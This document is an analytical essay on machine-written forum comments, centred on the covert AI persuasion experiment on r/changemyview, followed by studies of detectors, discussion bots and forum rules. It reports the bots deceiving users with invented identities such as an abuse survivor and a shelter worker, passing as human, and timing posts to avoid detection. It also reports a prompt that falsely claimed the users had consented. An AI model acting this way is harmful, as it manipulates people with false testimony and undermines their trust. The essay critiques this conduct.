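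A delta is better evidence than an upvote that a comment had an effect, because it comes from the person who held the opinion, but it doesn't always mean that the person gave the opinion up. In the team's example, a poster wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. One person replied that this would breed resentment between physics and English teachers. The poster gave a delta and thanked the commenter for pointing out factors the poster had ignored. Another commenter earned a delta after some back-and-forth by proposing better pay for all teachers, which is closer to a change of mind. A bystander thought the point about resentment only described a toxic English teacher, but that didn't cancel the delta.

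### From a new post to a reply

The team's software collected new posts and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, to check whether a good reply would need any knowledge from after 2023. It skipped posts that did, because the training data of at least one of the writing models ended then. It assigned the rest at random to three conditions, keeping the mix of subjects and the reading difficulty similar in each:

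- **Generic:** the models saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalised:** a separate model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The writing models received these guesses along with the post.
- **Community-aligned:** the writer was a version of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned on forum comments that had earned deltas.

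The generic and personalised replies came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reprints the prompt used to guess users' personal details. The team falsely told the model in this prompt that the users had given informed consent, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy.

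For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies and had a model compare them in pairs, dropping the loser each time until one was left. This is as much selection as a person picking the best of 16. A researcher then read the remaining reply to check that it wasn't harmful or unethical. The team has not reported how many comments its reviewers rejected, so the amount of additional human selection is unknown. Each comment went up after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes and never less than 10.

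This setup avoided the clues that had exposed thegentlemetre on AskReddit, which sometimes answered within a minute and wrote hundreds of comments in little more than a week. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the bots posted 1,783 comments over roughly four months. The team used 34 accounts, which averaged about 52 comments each, or three a week. But the writing models apparently had no access to an account's earlier comments. An account could therefore claim different life stories in different comments, and a reader who opened its history might have found the contradiction.

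### Rates of 17%, 18% and 9%

The team compared how often its comments earned a delta with how often people's direct replies did. It also compared the bots with individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. It classed those who had already earned at least 30 deltas as experts.

| | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Frequent commenters with a lower rate | Experts with a lower rate |
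|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| Human direct replies | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | | |

Profiling the posters, the most intrusive part of the experiment, raised the rate by only 1.2 percentage points. With about 160 posts in each condition, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than three times in four even if profiling did nothing. The experiment therefore did not show that profiling had an effect, though a small one remains possible.

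The fine-tuned model did about half as well as the others, even though it had learned from comments that had won deltas. Perhaps posters cared more about a thorough argument than about the forum's usual style. Or the 16 candidates in the tournament may have been less varied, since they all came from one model.

The accounts also collected more than 10,000 karma. Spread over 1,783 comments, that is about six points each.

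### What the headline rates leave out

The headline rates cover only 478 comments. The team commented on 1,061 posts but excluded the 55% that were later deleted. The Decoder reported 137 deltas for all 1,783 of the bots' comments, or 7.7%.

If the three conditions were about equal in size, the 478 comments earned about 70 deltas, which makes it possible to compare different ways of counting:

| Comments counted | Number | Deltas | Rate |
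|---|---|---|---|
| On posts that stayed up | 478 | about 70 | 14.6% |
| On all 1,061 posts, if the deleted ones produced no deltas | 1,061 | about 70 | 6.6% |
| All comments by the bots | 1,783 | 137 | 7.7% |
| All comments outside the 478 | 1,305 | about 67 | 5.1% |

Leaving out some deleted posts makes sense, because a reply that arrives after a post is deleted cannot earn a delta. But people who keep a post up are probably more interested in the replies and readier to give a delta. The bot's comment may also have influenced whether the poster deleted the post, in which case discarding deleted posts would undo part of the randomisation. The team could have checked for this by reporting how many posts were deleted in each condition.

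It is also unclear whether the team left deleted posts out of the human baseline. If it did, including them would probably lower the human rate too, and the bots would keep much of their advantage. If the human figure already includes deleted posts, the fair comparison is with the bots' rates of 6.6% or 7.7%, which are between two and three times the human rate, a much smaller gap than the team's "three to six times".

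The number of threads does not match either. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) studied an archive of the bots' comments that the moderators released with Reddit's permission. The archive has 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, about 450 more threads than the team reported commenting on. The bots left almost exactly one comment per thread, so follow-up replies can't explain the difference. The team may have run a trial before it started measuring, but it has not explained the discrepancy.

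### A human baseline that includes everyone

The human rate of 2.7% counts every direct reply, including hasty ones. Suppose that of 1,000 human replies, 900 are quick remarks that earn a delta 1% of the time, and 100 are careful arguments that earn one 18% of the time. Together they earn 27 deltas, or 2.7%, even though the careful writers are as persuasive as the best bots.

The ranking of individual members partly answers this objection, since only about one frequent commenter in a hundred beat the generic and personalised bots. But a member's average mixes careful replies with careless ones, whereas every bot comment had won a tournament against fifteen others. It would be fairer to compare the bots with human replies of similar length. The median bot comment had 226 words, according to Jaidka and Ahmed, and long comments do well on this forum. In *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard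 members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView*, the top delta earners wrote longer comments than equally active members who persuaded fewer people.

The bots also replied early, but the team reports that its results held when it controlled for the time between post and comment. The humans had the advantage of choosing which posts to answer, presumably on subjects they knew something about, while the bots had to answer whatever the software gave them.

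Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, suggest that some of the posters may also have been bots, so that models were persuading other models. The team could not rule this out. But bot posters would presumably give deltas to human commenters as well, so they could explain the result only if there were many of them and they preferred machine-written arguments, and nobody has shown either.

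### Users who "never raised concerns"

The team reported that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". If accurate, this is remarkable, because GPT-2's account on LessWrong and GPT-4chan both attracted suspicion within a day or two. But the claim covers only what users wrote in public. r/changemyview tells members to message the moderators instead of accusing each other of arguing in bad faith, so someone who suspected a bot had a reason not to say so in the thread. The team could not see those messages, and it did not contact the moderators until 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended.

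The deltas are better evidence that the bots passed as human. A poster who credits a commenter with changing their view probably believes the commenter is a person, especially on a forum that bans undisclosed bots. But the 137 deltas don't show what the thousands of people who read the comments and moved on believed.

Reddit may have noticed the accounts during the experiment. Alpert and Adams report that the company removed 21 of the 34 accounts, and Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said it had been able to detect many of them. It is unclear whether Reddit removed them during the experiment or only after the researchers disclosed it. If the removals came during the experiment, Reddit's software or staff had identified most of the accounts while users were still treating them as people. That would fit the blind tests, where software often did much better than readers, and a platform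 can also see things that readers can't, such as which accounts connect from the same place. Removals made only after the disclosure would not be evidence that Reddit had detected the accounts.

### Invented lives

The bots often argued from invented personal experience. In a thread touching on immigration, one account described itself as a centre-right centrist with a Hispanic wife, and explained how her parents, aunts and other relatives had come to the United States and how they voted. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes bots posing as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and someone who worked at a domestic violence shelter. Another bot, posing as a former surrogate mother, argued against a ban on paid surrogacy.

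The invented personal histories were planned. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a document of intended prompts that Raphael Wimmer found. The model was to avoid "deception and lying about facts and real events", but the next sentence allowed it to make up a persona and share details of that persona's past. These instructions conflict, because people on the forum support their opinions with their own experiences, and inventing such experiences is lying about facts.

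Willison concluded that the experiment may show that debaters who can invent a suitable life story do better than debaters who have to stick to their own, rather than how models compare with people. This is the most serious objection to the headline result, and the team could easily have tested it by adding a condition in which the models were forbidden to claim any personal experience. If those comments had also earned deltas 17% of the time, the objection would fail.

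Jaidka and Ahmed measured how common such claims were by having a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, label each of the 1,532 released comments. They checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors.

| What the comment did | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with the poster or corrected them | 93.3% |
| Cited an outside authority, such as a law or a research report | 74.8% |
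| Conceded a point or partly agreed | 72.6% |
| Appealed to first-hand experience | 64.7% |
| Referred to the identity of the person it answered | 46.1% |
| Claimed a personal identity | 42.9% |
| Claimed formal credentials | 3.9% |

The 42.9% covers any claim to a demographic, professional or experiential identity, from working in tech to having survived abuse. Claims to formal training were rare, even though the press mentioned bots posing as doctors and lawyers. But if the labels are right, 991 comments relied partly on invented first-hand experience.

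Jaidka and Ahmed cite earlier studies of human comments on the same forum. Most of those comments made no claim to authority, and the ones that did relied more on personal experience than on outside sources. The bots cited outside sources far more often, in three quarters of their comments. The earlier studies include no human figure for identity claims, so it isn't known whether the bots' 42.9% is high, since people on r/changemyview mention their jobs and families too. The human comments also came from other samples, and Jaidka and Ahmed want a comparison with human replies in the same threads.

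Their analysis covers the text of the comments but not the votes or deltas, so it cannot show whether the invented identities made the comments more persuasive. Someone could find out by comparing how often the 657 released comments that claimed an identity earned deltas with how often the 875 that did not claim one did.

### Does a delta measure substance?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Posters can award a delta for either. Anyone can evaluate the argument that unequal pay would make teachers resent each other, and it is just as good or bad if a bot makes it. But a poster who gives a delta to a shelter worker for describing what she has seen is relying on her as a witness, and if she doesn't exist, her account is false evidence.

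Readers of Retraction Watch, a site that covers research misconduct, argued about the same point. One asked why it mattered that an AI wrote a comment if the comment had an effect. Another replied that changing one's mind online depends on believing that a person wrote the comment, because an invented single Black parent may reflect real ones or just be a mixture of stereotypes. The first view seems right to me for arguments but wrong for testimony, and the bots used both, often in the same comment.

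The outside sources are harder to classify as substance or manner. A relevant study can add substance to a thread, and the top human delta earners also cite more external evidence than other members. But Jaidka and Ahmed counted whether a comment cited a source, not whether the source exists or supports the claim, and language models can invent references, as Basbøll found with GPT-3. Until somebody checks the bots' references, the 74.8% mostly describes how they wrote.

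A delta also records a poster's view on the day they award it. No one checked whether those posters still agreed a month later, and the team could hardly have asked them without revealing the experiment.

The posters had also volunteered to be persuaded, which limits how far the result applies to other people. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

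Posters on r/changemyview did not know that the commenter was a machine, but like the people in Kalla's open conversation, they knew it was trying to change their minds. It isn't surprising that many of them were persuaded. The Zurich team warned that similar bots could be used to sway public opinion or interfere in elections. Most people such a campaign would target have not asked anyone to argue with them, so Kalla's smaller figure is probably the better guide to its effect.

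### Whether the team could have asked

The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the researchers apologised for breaking the ban on AI-generated comments but thought the subject important enough to justify doing so. They said that disclosing that an AI had written the comments would have made the study unfeasible. They also considered the setting ethical because people come to the forum to hear arguments against their own views.

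The moderators replied that researchers had already studied manipulation by language models extensively without experimenting on people who had not agreed to it. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts and recruited testers. That design can't show how posters react in a live thread, so the Zurich team was right that its experiment could measure something new. But its argument only justifies not telling posters which comments came from a machine. The researchers could have asked the moderators for permission in confidence without spoiling the experiment.

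The moderators would probably have refused, though they say they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand. Another Retraction Watch reader pointed out that expecting a refusal is never an acceptable reason not to ask. Experiments with bots also don't always need secrecy. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested a bot openly labelled as AI.

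Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, agrees that committees can sometimes waive consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she says she would check that the risk is no greater than in daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the knowledge is worth it. Afterwards the researchers must tell participants what happened and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers need a school's permission to work there.

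Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. She admitted she might not have foreseen such a persona. But the planned prompts explicitly allowed the models to invent personas, so a committee that read them could have asked which ones were off limits.

The team's main safeguard was to review every comment for harm, but they approved the story of statutory rape. They also approved a comment that, according to The Decoder, argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. A reviewer who reads comments one at a time may well look for insults and dangerous advice, and miss the harm that a calm, sympathetic story does to a real survivor who takes comfort from it or confides in its author.

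Alpert and Adams add that the ethics committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the team never sought approval for the switch to personal profiling. If so, the team took an extra ethical risk for those 1.2 percentage points.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum, and asked whether it could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. Suspicion of bots does more damage on r/changemyview than it did on /pol/, where users lost little that they valued. r/changemyview depends on members taking a stranger's argument seriously enough to admit they were wrong.

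### The university, Reddit and the outcome

The university's ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024 as one of four studies, the only one that used bots. It called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify it better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding. The team ignored at least the part about the rules, but stated in its write-up that the committee had approved the study.

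When the moderators complained, the committee investigated and gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It would not try to stop publication because it considered that disproportionate, given the importance of the insights and the minimal risks. The university later distanced itself from the project, telling Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students were involved at the time (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*).

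Reddit took a harder line. Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. The company banned all the accounts and, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025), stepped up its efforts to verify that users are human.

The researchers then decided not to publish, took their write-up offline and issued a "full and deeply felt apology". The university began an internal inquiry, and its ethics committee promised stricter reviews that would involve online communities before experiments start. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation, partly because she first had to establish whether the university or the individual researchers were responsible. Neither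 the university nor Reddit seems to have announced how the inquiry or the legal demands ended.

The decision not to publish has made the results harder to check. The released comments are not labeled by condition or model, so outsiders cannot recalculate the three delta rates or tell which condition produced which invented personas. Only the team could explain what happened on the 583 posts it discarded.

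## Whether machine-written comments add substance or only volume

The bots on r/changemyview earned deltas with arguments, references and invented life stories, and a delta doesn't show which of these persuaded the poster. A comment can add a new argument, information that readers can check, first-hand experience, or a question that prompts a useful reply. In the thread about the heat pump dryer, one person might argue that three hours hardly matter if the machine runs overnight. Others might quote its energy use per load, describe two winters of drying towels in it, or ask how many loads the poster washes in a week.

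A language model can supply everything here except the two winters, which it would have to invent. It can bring real experience into a thread only by asking the question, because someone who owns the dryer may answer.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, sort Reddit communities along similar lines. In r/techsupport, a good reply is a fact or a procedure. In r/GriefSupport, people want a reply from someone who understands, so the reply's value depends on a person having written it. They cite an experiment in which people found the same supportive message less helpful once they knew an AI had written it.

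How much a comment adds also depends on what the reader could easily get elsewhere. In 2020 hardly anyone on AskReddit could have asked GPT-3 themselves. Today someone who asks a forum has often already tried a chatbot or decided not to, so a pasted chatbot answer can be correct but useless to them.

### New arguments

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, tested how varied models' arguments are. They collected 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 New York Times debates and had five models from different companies answer the same questions. A main argument counted as unique if no other essay in the same group made substantially the same one. By this measure, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

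A large group offers more chances of a match, so the researchers compared samples of equal size. If an argument has $d$ matches in a group of $n$ essays, the chance that it is unique in a random sample of $m$ essays is

$$\frac{\binom{n-1-d}{m-1}}{\binom{n-1}{m-1}}$$

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Two of the nine human writers argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. If a random sample of five human essays includes one of these two, the chance that no other essay in it makes the same argument is $\binom{7}{4}/\binom{8}{4} = 35/70$, or 50%. All five models made this argument, so the chance for each of their essays is zero. Of the other human writers, one argued that hygiene rules differ between cultures and cause misunderstandings, and another that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

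Asking for variety helped, and a typical model then covered about half of the distinct human arguments. The five models together covered 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made. They also produced many arguments that no human writer had used, some of which might be worth reading.

The newspaper presumably invited people who disagreed with each other, so its human writers were probably more varied than the commenters under an ordinary forum post. The models also wrote without seeing the other essays, whereas a bot in a thread can read what people have already said.

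Vuk and colleagues used this advantage in two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people in the UK. Groups of four or five discussed for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a model compared the conversation with a list of arguments and picked a missing one at random. The bot then asked the group whether they had considered it, and added a short explanation.

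The researchers gave the bot different labels and counted the distinct arguments that each group's human members voiced:

| Bot's label | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Ordinary participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| AI moderator | not tested | 16.6 |
| AI participant | not tested | 16.4 |

The bot made three suggestions, and groups with the bot voiced roughly one or two more arguments than groups without it. People could have produced that gain just by repeating some of the suggestions, but at least once they built on one. After the bot mentioned that AI can spot rare symptoms, one person remarked that AI could replace a nurse in detecting problems, and another asked about mass unemployment among nurses.

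Labelling the bot as AI made no significant difference. In the second experiment, the number of arguments per person rose significantly only when the bot appeared as a moderator rather than an ordinary participant, with or without the AI label. An operator who wants to widen a discussion therefore has little reason to hide that the bot is a machine.

In the second experiment, people who had discussed with the bot felt that group members had less equal opportunity to contribute, and in most conditions they found the discussion less representative. The researchers suspect that the bot's suggestions, which ignored where the conversation was going, seemed intrusive.

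The model's contribution was also small. The researchers compiled the list from the answers of 66 experts and wrote the explanations themselves, so the model only had to identify what was missing. If it had also written the list, it would probably have included the common arguments and left out many that only one person would think of.

### Replies and questions

Many forum comments get no answer, and a bot can at least provide one. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had 221 students discuss Thanksgiving memories over four days in nine online threads. Three threads had only human participants. In the others, one of four AI agents got a chance to respond after every two human comments. The agents had no individual labels, but the consent form warned everyone that AI might take part.

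Without agents, 63% of the students received no reply. This fell to 27% with generic agents and 21% with agents that imitated particular kinds of Reddit users. Most of this drop could come from the agents' own replies. If each student posted once and the agents answered half of them at random, the share without a reply would fall from 63% to about 32%, even if the students replied to each other no more than before.

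The students' own comments were more varied in threads with agents. Their average similarity was 0.40 without agents and 0.30 to 0.31 with agents, where higher means more alike. Part of the difference may be chance, because each condition had only three threads and an unusual early comment can send a whole thread in a new direction.

The agents probably did not achieve this by writing varied comments. In a separate simulation, the researchers had a model continue real Reddit discussions. The similarity between comments was 0.54 for generic agents, 0.46 for agents with a persona, and 0.23 for people.

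The generic agents tended to ask questions, while the persona agents more often told invented "personal experiences" of Thanksgiving. Both approaches can prompt a student to share a real memory, but an invented story adds a false one to the thread. The bots on r/changemyview also used invented experiences when they joined conversations.

A model that asks good questions also has to hold back when a discussion doesn't need them. The 2026 paper *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* compared when people and models would step in to guide an online discussion, and found the models much more likely to do so. In 36 cases, no human participant agreed with the models' majority. In the examples the paper discusses, people were telling stories rather than debating, and it suggests that the human participants saw no need for a moderator.

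### Longer comments and lower ratings

Most machine-written text reaches forums through people who use a model to help them write. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, tested what this does to a discussion. They put 680 Americans into groups of five, and each group had three ten-minute discussions, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. In each of the others, all five members had the same tool, which ran on GPT-4o:

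- a chat assistant beside the thread
- ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral
- feedback on a draft comment
- ideas for starting a conversation

All four tools made comments longer. Comments averaged about 29 words with the chat assistant, compared with 19 in the groups without AI. But participants who had the chat assistant or the conversation ideas found other people's comments less informative and lower in quality. Dislikes rose with every tool, and participants rated the replies they received lower with every tool except the ready-made replies.

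Only the conversation ideas significantly raised a comment's chance of getting a reply. They also spread participation more evenly, but people in those groups thought less of what they read. More replies and more balanced participation are good signs for a forum, but they aren't enough to show that anyone learned more.

The lower ratings may be partly due to people suspecting that a machine wrote the comments. People who had an AI tool could easily guess that the rest of their group had one too. They thought 38% to 44% of the others had used AI, compared with 14% in the groups without tools. The experiment can't separate the effect of this suspicion from a real drop in quality. Only 13% to 16% of comments written with the chat assistant overlapped directly with its output.

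People also used the chat assistant to try to check facts, which is more valuable than drafting. These attempts made up about a quarter of their 960 requests, and 40% of the requests about oats. A person who checks a claim before posting it can add real information to a thread, even if the comment contains none of the model's words.

Vuk and colleagues' bot probably did better because its three short messages contained something the group had not yet said. The tools in Møller and colleagues' experiment helped everyone write more, whether or not they had anything to add.

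### How Reddit users vote on suspected machine text

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for machine-written comments in 51 Reddit communities from January 2022 to December 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that measures how closely a text follows the statistical patterns of a language model, and counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector put the probability at 99% or more. They excluded comments under 250 tokens (roughly 175 words), leaving 9 million of the original 38 million.

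Machine text was rare in most places. Its monthly share peaked at 8.5% on r/teenagers in February 2023 and at 6.3% on r/askscience that July, but never exceeded 1.3% on r/politics. The researchers found very little on r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth. They used a strict threshold, and lowering it to 95% doubles the estimated share.

They then compared scores within each community and month, which gave 102 comparisons with enough comments of both kinds. In 76, the scores showed no consistent difference. In 25, the machine comments scored higher, and in one, on r/worldnews in June 2023, they scored lower. Chance alone would have produced about five differences, split between the two directions.

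Ten of the 25 were from r/relationship_advice, where the average effect size was 0.28. If ties are ignored, this means a randomly chosen machine comment outscored a randomly chosen human one about 64% of the time.

The machine comments were also longer, averaging 419 words against 253 in the discussion communities, and long comments may do better regardless of who writes them. La Cava and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match comments by topic or by the author's popularity. Seven of the differences came from r/teenagers, and some of those predate ChatGPT's release. The early text that the detector flagged there often lacked punctuation and repeated itself. The researchers attribute it to older text generators, but the detector might also flag teenagers who paste the same joke over and over.

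The higher scores do not seem to come from more substance. La Cava and colleagues ran the comments through classifiers that estimate what a message conveys. Human comments rated higher for factual knowledge in every type of community except discussion forums. In every type, human comments also rated higher for drawing parallels with the writer's own life, while machine comments rated higher for admiration and appreciation. The classifiers measure how a sentence sounds, not whether it is true. Still, someone who asks for relationship advice may well upvote a long, appreciative reply that contains little advice. The argument on LessWrong that votes would sort good comments from bad assumed that readers vote for substance.

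A hobbyist's test of GPT-4 accounts on Reddit is much weaker evidence. The accounts collected 252 karma from 92 comments, or about 2.7 each. As with thegentlemetre's comments on AskReddit, that total could come from one popular comment and many that readers ignored.

### Are the answers still human?

Ibrahim and Zaki asked whether people had stopped asking each other for help after ChatGPT appeared, and whether machines had begun to write the answers. They scored 223,775 Reddit comments with two detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. Some comments came from communities where a model could easily answer the questions, such as r/legaladvice, and others from hobby communities such as r/knitting. They compared January 2021–November 2022 with January 2024–November 2025.

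They avoided labelling any single comment as human or machine. If $\bar d$ is the average detector score of a group's comments, they calculated

$$\delta = (\bar d_{\text{advice, after}} - \bar d_{\text{advice, before}}) - (\bar d_{\text{hobby, after}} - \bar d_{\text{hobby, before}})$$

A detector that always scores some writers too high makes the same error before and after, so the error cancels. The researchers also had models write replies to real posts and measured how far these scored above human text. They divided $\delta$, the change in score in the advice communities relative to the hobby ones, by that distance to estimate the change in the share of machine-written comments. For Fast-DetectGPT, $\delta$ was −0.065 and GPT-4o's replies scored 1.15 above human text, so the share would have fallen by 5.7 percentage points in the advice communities relative to the hobby ones.

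Binoculars measured a change of −0.5 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +2.2), which did not confirm the fall. Neither detector showed machine comments rising faster in advice communities than in hobby communities.

This result concerns only the difference between the groups, so $\delta$ would still be about zero if machines had taken over an extra tenth of the comments in both. It also covers only text that the detectors can recognise. Binoculars rated a reply by GPT-4o as more likely to be machine-written than a human one 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For replies by the newer model GLM-5.2, the figure was only 70%, which Ibrahim and Zaki considered too low to use. Fast-DetectGPT did worse, at 55%.

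La Cava and colleagues also used Fast-DetectGPT. They applied it to longer comments, which are easier to classify, but they may have had the same problem with newer models. They found that use was heaviest in the months after ChatGPT's release, then fell to a lower and steadier level. People may have lost interest once the novelty wore off, moved to models that the detector missed, or started editing the output before posting it.

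### What undetected text does to the figures

Machine-written comments that a detector misses are counted as human. Suppose a forum has 1,000 comments, 200 of them machine-written, and the detector finds only the 20 clumsiest. Human comments average 5 points, the 20 detected comments average 4, and the other 180 machine-written comments average 8.

| | Comments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as machine | 20 | 4.0 |
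| Classified as human | 980 | 5.6 |
| Actually machine | 200 | 7.6 |
| Actually human | 800 | 5.0 |

If machines wrote 20% of the comments and readers liked them more than human ones, a researcher who detected only some of them could report that machines wrote 2% and that readers liked them less. If the undetected comments were instead the dull ones that everybody ignored, the error would make machine text look better than it is.

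Detectors are most likely to miss comments that someone chose from many candidates or edited carefully, so the scores of detected comments reflect careless use of a model better than skilled use.

The r/changemyview experiment began in November 2024. The forum was one of the 51 communities La Cava and colleagues studied, so the last two months of their data probably include some of the bots' comments. Any comments the detector missed counted as examples of how people write there.

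Chakraborty and colleagues avoided this problem by using human comments written before ChatGPT's release. Researchers who want to compare machine comments with human ones from the same month cannot do this, and the comparison will get harder as the models improve.

### Moltbook

Moltbook shows how easily machines can fill a forum. The site resembles Reddit but is meant only for AI agents, programs that read and post by themselves. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) analysed the site's first two weeks and found that four accounts had written 131,399 of 405,707 comments (32.4%). They wrote almost all of them on 5 February, averaging more than one comment a second.

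The four accounts usually commented within about 12 minutes of a new post, while other comments took 2.4 hours on average. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person was running all four. After the site intervened, their share of comments fell to 0.5%.

Their comments were more varied than other accounts' comments, with an average similarity of 0.157 against 0.258, so software that measures variety would have rated this flood of comments above the ordinary conversation. This is a reason to be careful with similarity scores like the ones from the Thanksgiving threads, which can show that comments differ from each other but not that any of them is worth reading.

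There was little conversation on the rest of Moltbook either. Nearly 94% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks. An earlier analysis that Li cites found that more than 93% of comments received no reply and about a third of all messages were copies of popular templates.

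People were more involved than the site's rules suggest. Agents that run by themselves wake at fixed intervals, so Li treated irregular posting times as a sign of human prompting. By this measure, people were influencing about 55% of the accounts that posted often enough to classify. Among threads with at least two levels of replies, those started by these accounts averaged 24 comments, compared with 15 for those started by agents that seemed to be acting alone.

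## Rules against machine-written comments on Hacker News, Reddit and LessWrong

In March 2026, three forums changed how they deal with machine-written text. Hacker News added a ban on machine-written comments to its published guidelines, LessWrong told its members to label most machine-written text, and Reddit announced checks on accounts that look automated.

### The ban on Hacker News

Hacker News had never allowed generated comments, but newcomers could not find the rule in the site's guidelines. In August 2025 the moderator dang was still reluctant to add it because he thought that it arguably followed from the existing text and that users were handling the problem well.

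That December, a user called embedding-shape asked in an *Ask HN* thread whether the guidelines should forbid replies of the "I asked Gemini, and Gemini said" kind. Another regular, tptacek, answered that such replies already broke the rules. He compared Hacker News to a common-law system, with the guidelines as its constitution and the moderators' comments as its court decisions. The first user still found it odd that people learned about a rule only by breaking it, especially since a downvote comes without a reason. In tptacek's view, nobody reads a long list of rules, and writing a rule down invites arguments about its exact wording.

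Two months later, a blogger who suspected that bots had overrun the site compared about 700 comments from newly registered accounts with about 700 recent comments from the site as a whole. Marginalia's *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* (2026) reported em dashes, arrows and similar symbols in 17.47% of the new accounts' comments and 1.83% of the site-wide sample.

These two figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the new accounts' text came from models. Let $q$ be the share of machine-written comments that contain at least one of these symbols. If people with new accounts type them as rarely as everyone else, the machine-written share of the new accounts' comments is

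$$m = \frac{0.1747 - 0.0183}{q - 0.0183}$$

$m$ would be 16% if every machine-written comment contained such a symbol, and 32% if only half of them did. Comments that a person wrote and a model polished count as machine-written here.

The assumption about human newcomers may be wrong. Some writing software inserts em dashes automatically, and established users may have stopped typing them to avoid suspicion. A single bot could also have written many of the 700 comments. Still, a tenfold difference is hard to explain without a lot of machine-written text.

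The guideline that followed in March reads: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." The user usefulposter submitted a link to it, titled *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments*, and the submission received 4,102 points and 1,582 comments in about a day.

Many of the objections concerned the words "AI-edited". One user asked whether looking up a synonym with a model would count. Another, who is autistic, had been running work messages through a model because colleagues found the originals rude. According to dang, the moderators included AI editing in the rule to protect people like these. He had seen many users get flamed for fixing a comment's grammar with ChatGPT, and he didn't want that to happen to people worried about their English. He also said the moderators deliberately leave the rules imprecise and would apply this one with care.

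Users do much of the enforcement by downvoting or flagging comments they think a model wrote. By about June 2026 the site was also classifying comments as generated. When it classified one user's comments this way, dang conceded that it was impossible to know for sure, but said the site was "getting inundated" and had to rely on imperfect measures. In most of the similar cases he had traced, the user had run the text through a tool such as a grammar checker, which left signs of model writing. These users did not think of this as AI editing, so they could break the rule and still sincerely deny having used AI.

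The ban doesn't cover the articles that people link to. In July 2026, levkk proposed in another *Ask HN* thread that users should be able to mark these articles as AI-generated, and dang answered that readers were developing an allergy to anything that sounds like a model. He planned to ask people why they flag a post, with AI generation as one of the choices.

### Labelled blocks on LessWrong

LessWrong's earlier policy, from 2025, let members use a model for writing assistance if they spent at least one minute on every 50 words, left out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. Unedited output could go into a labeled collapsible section, as long as the post or comment made sense without it.

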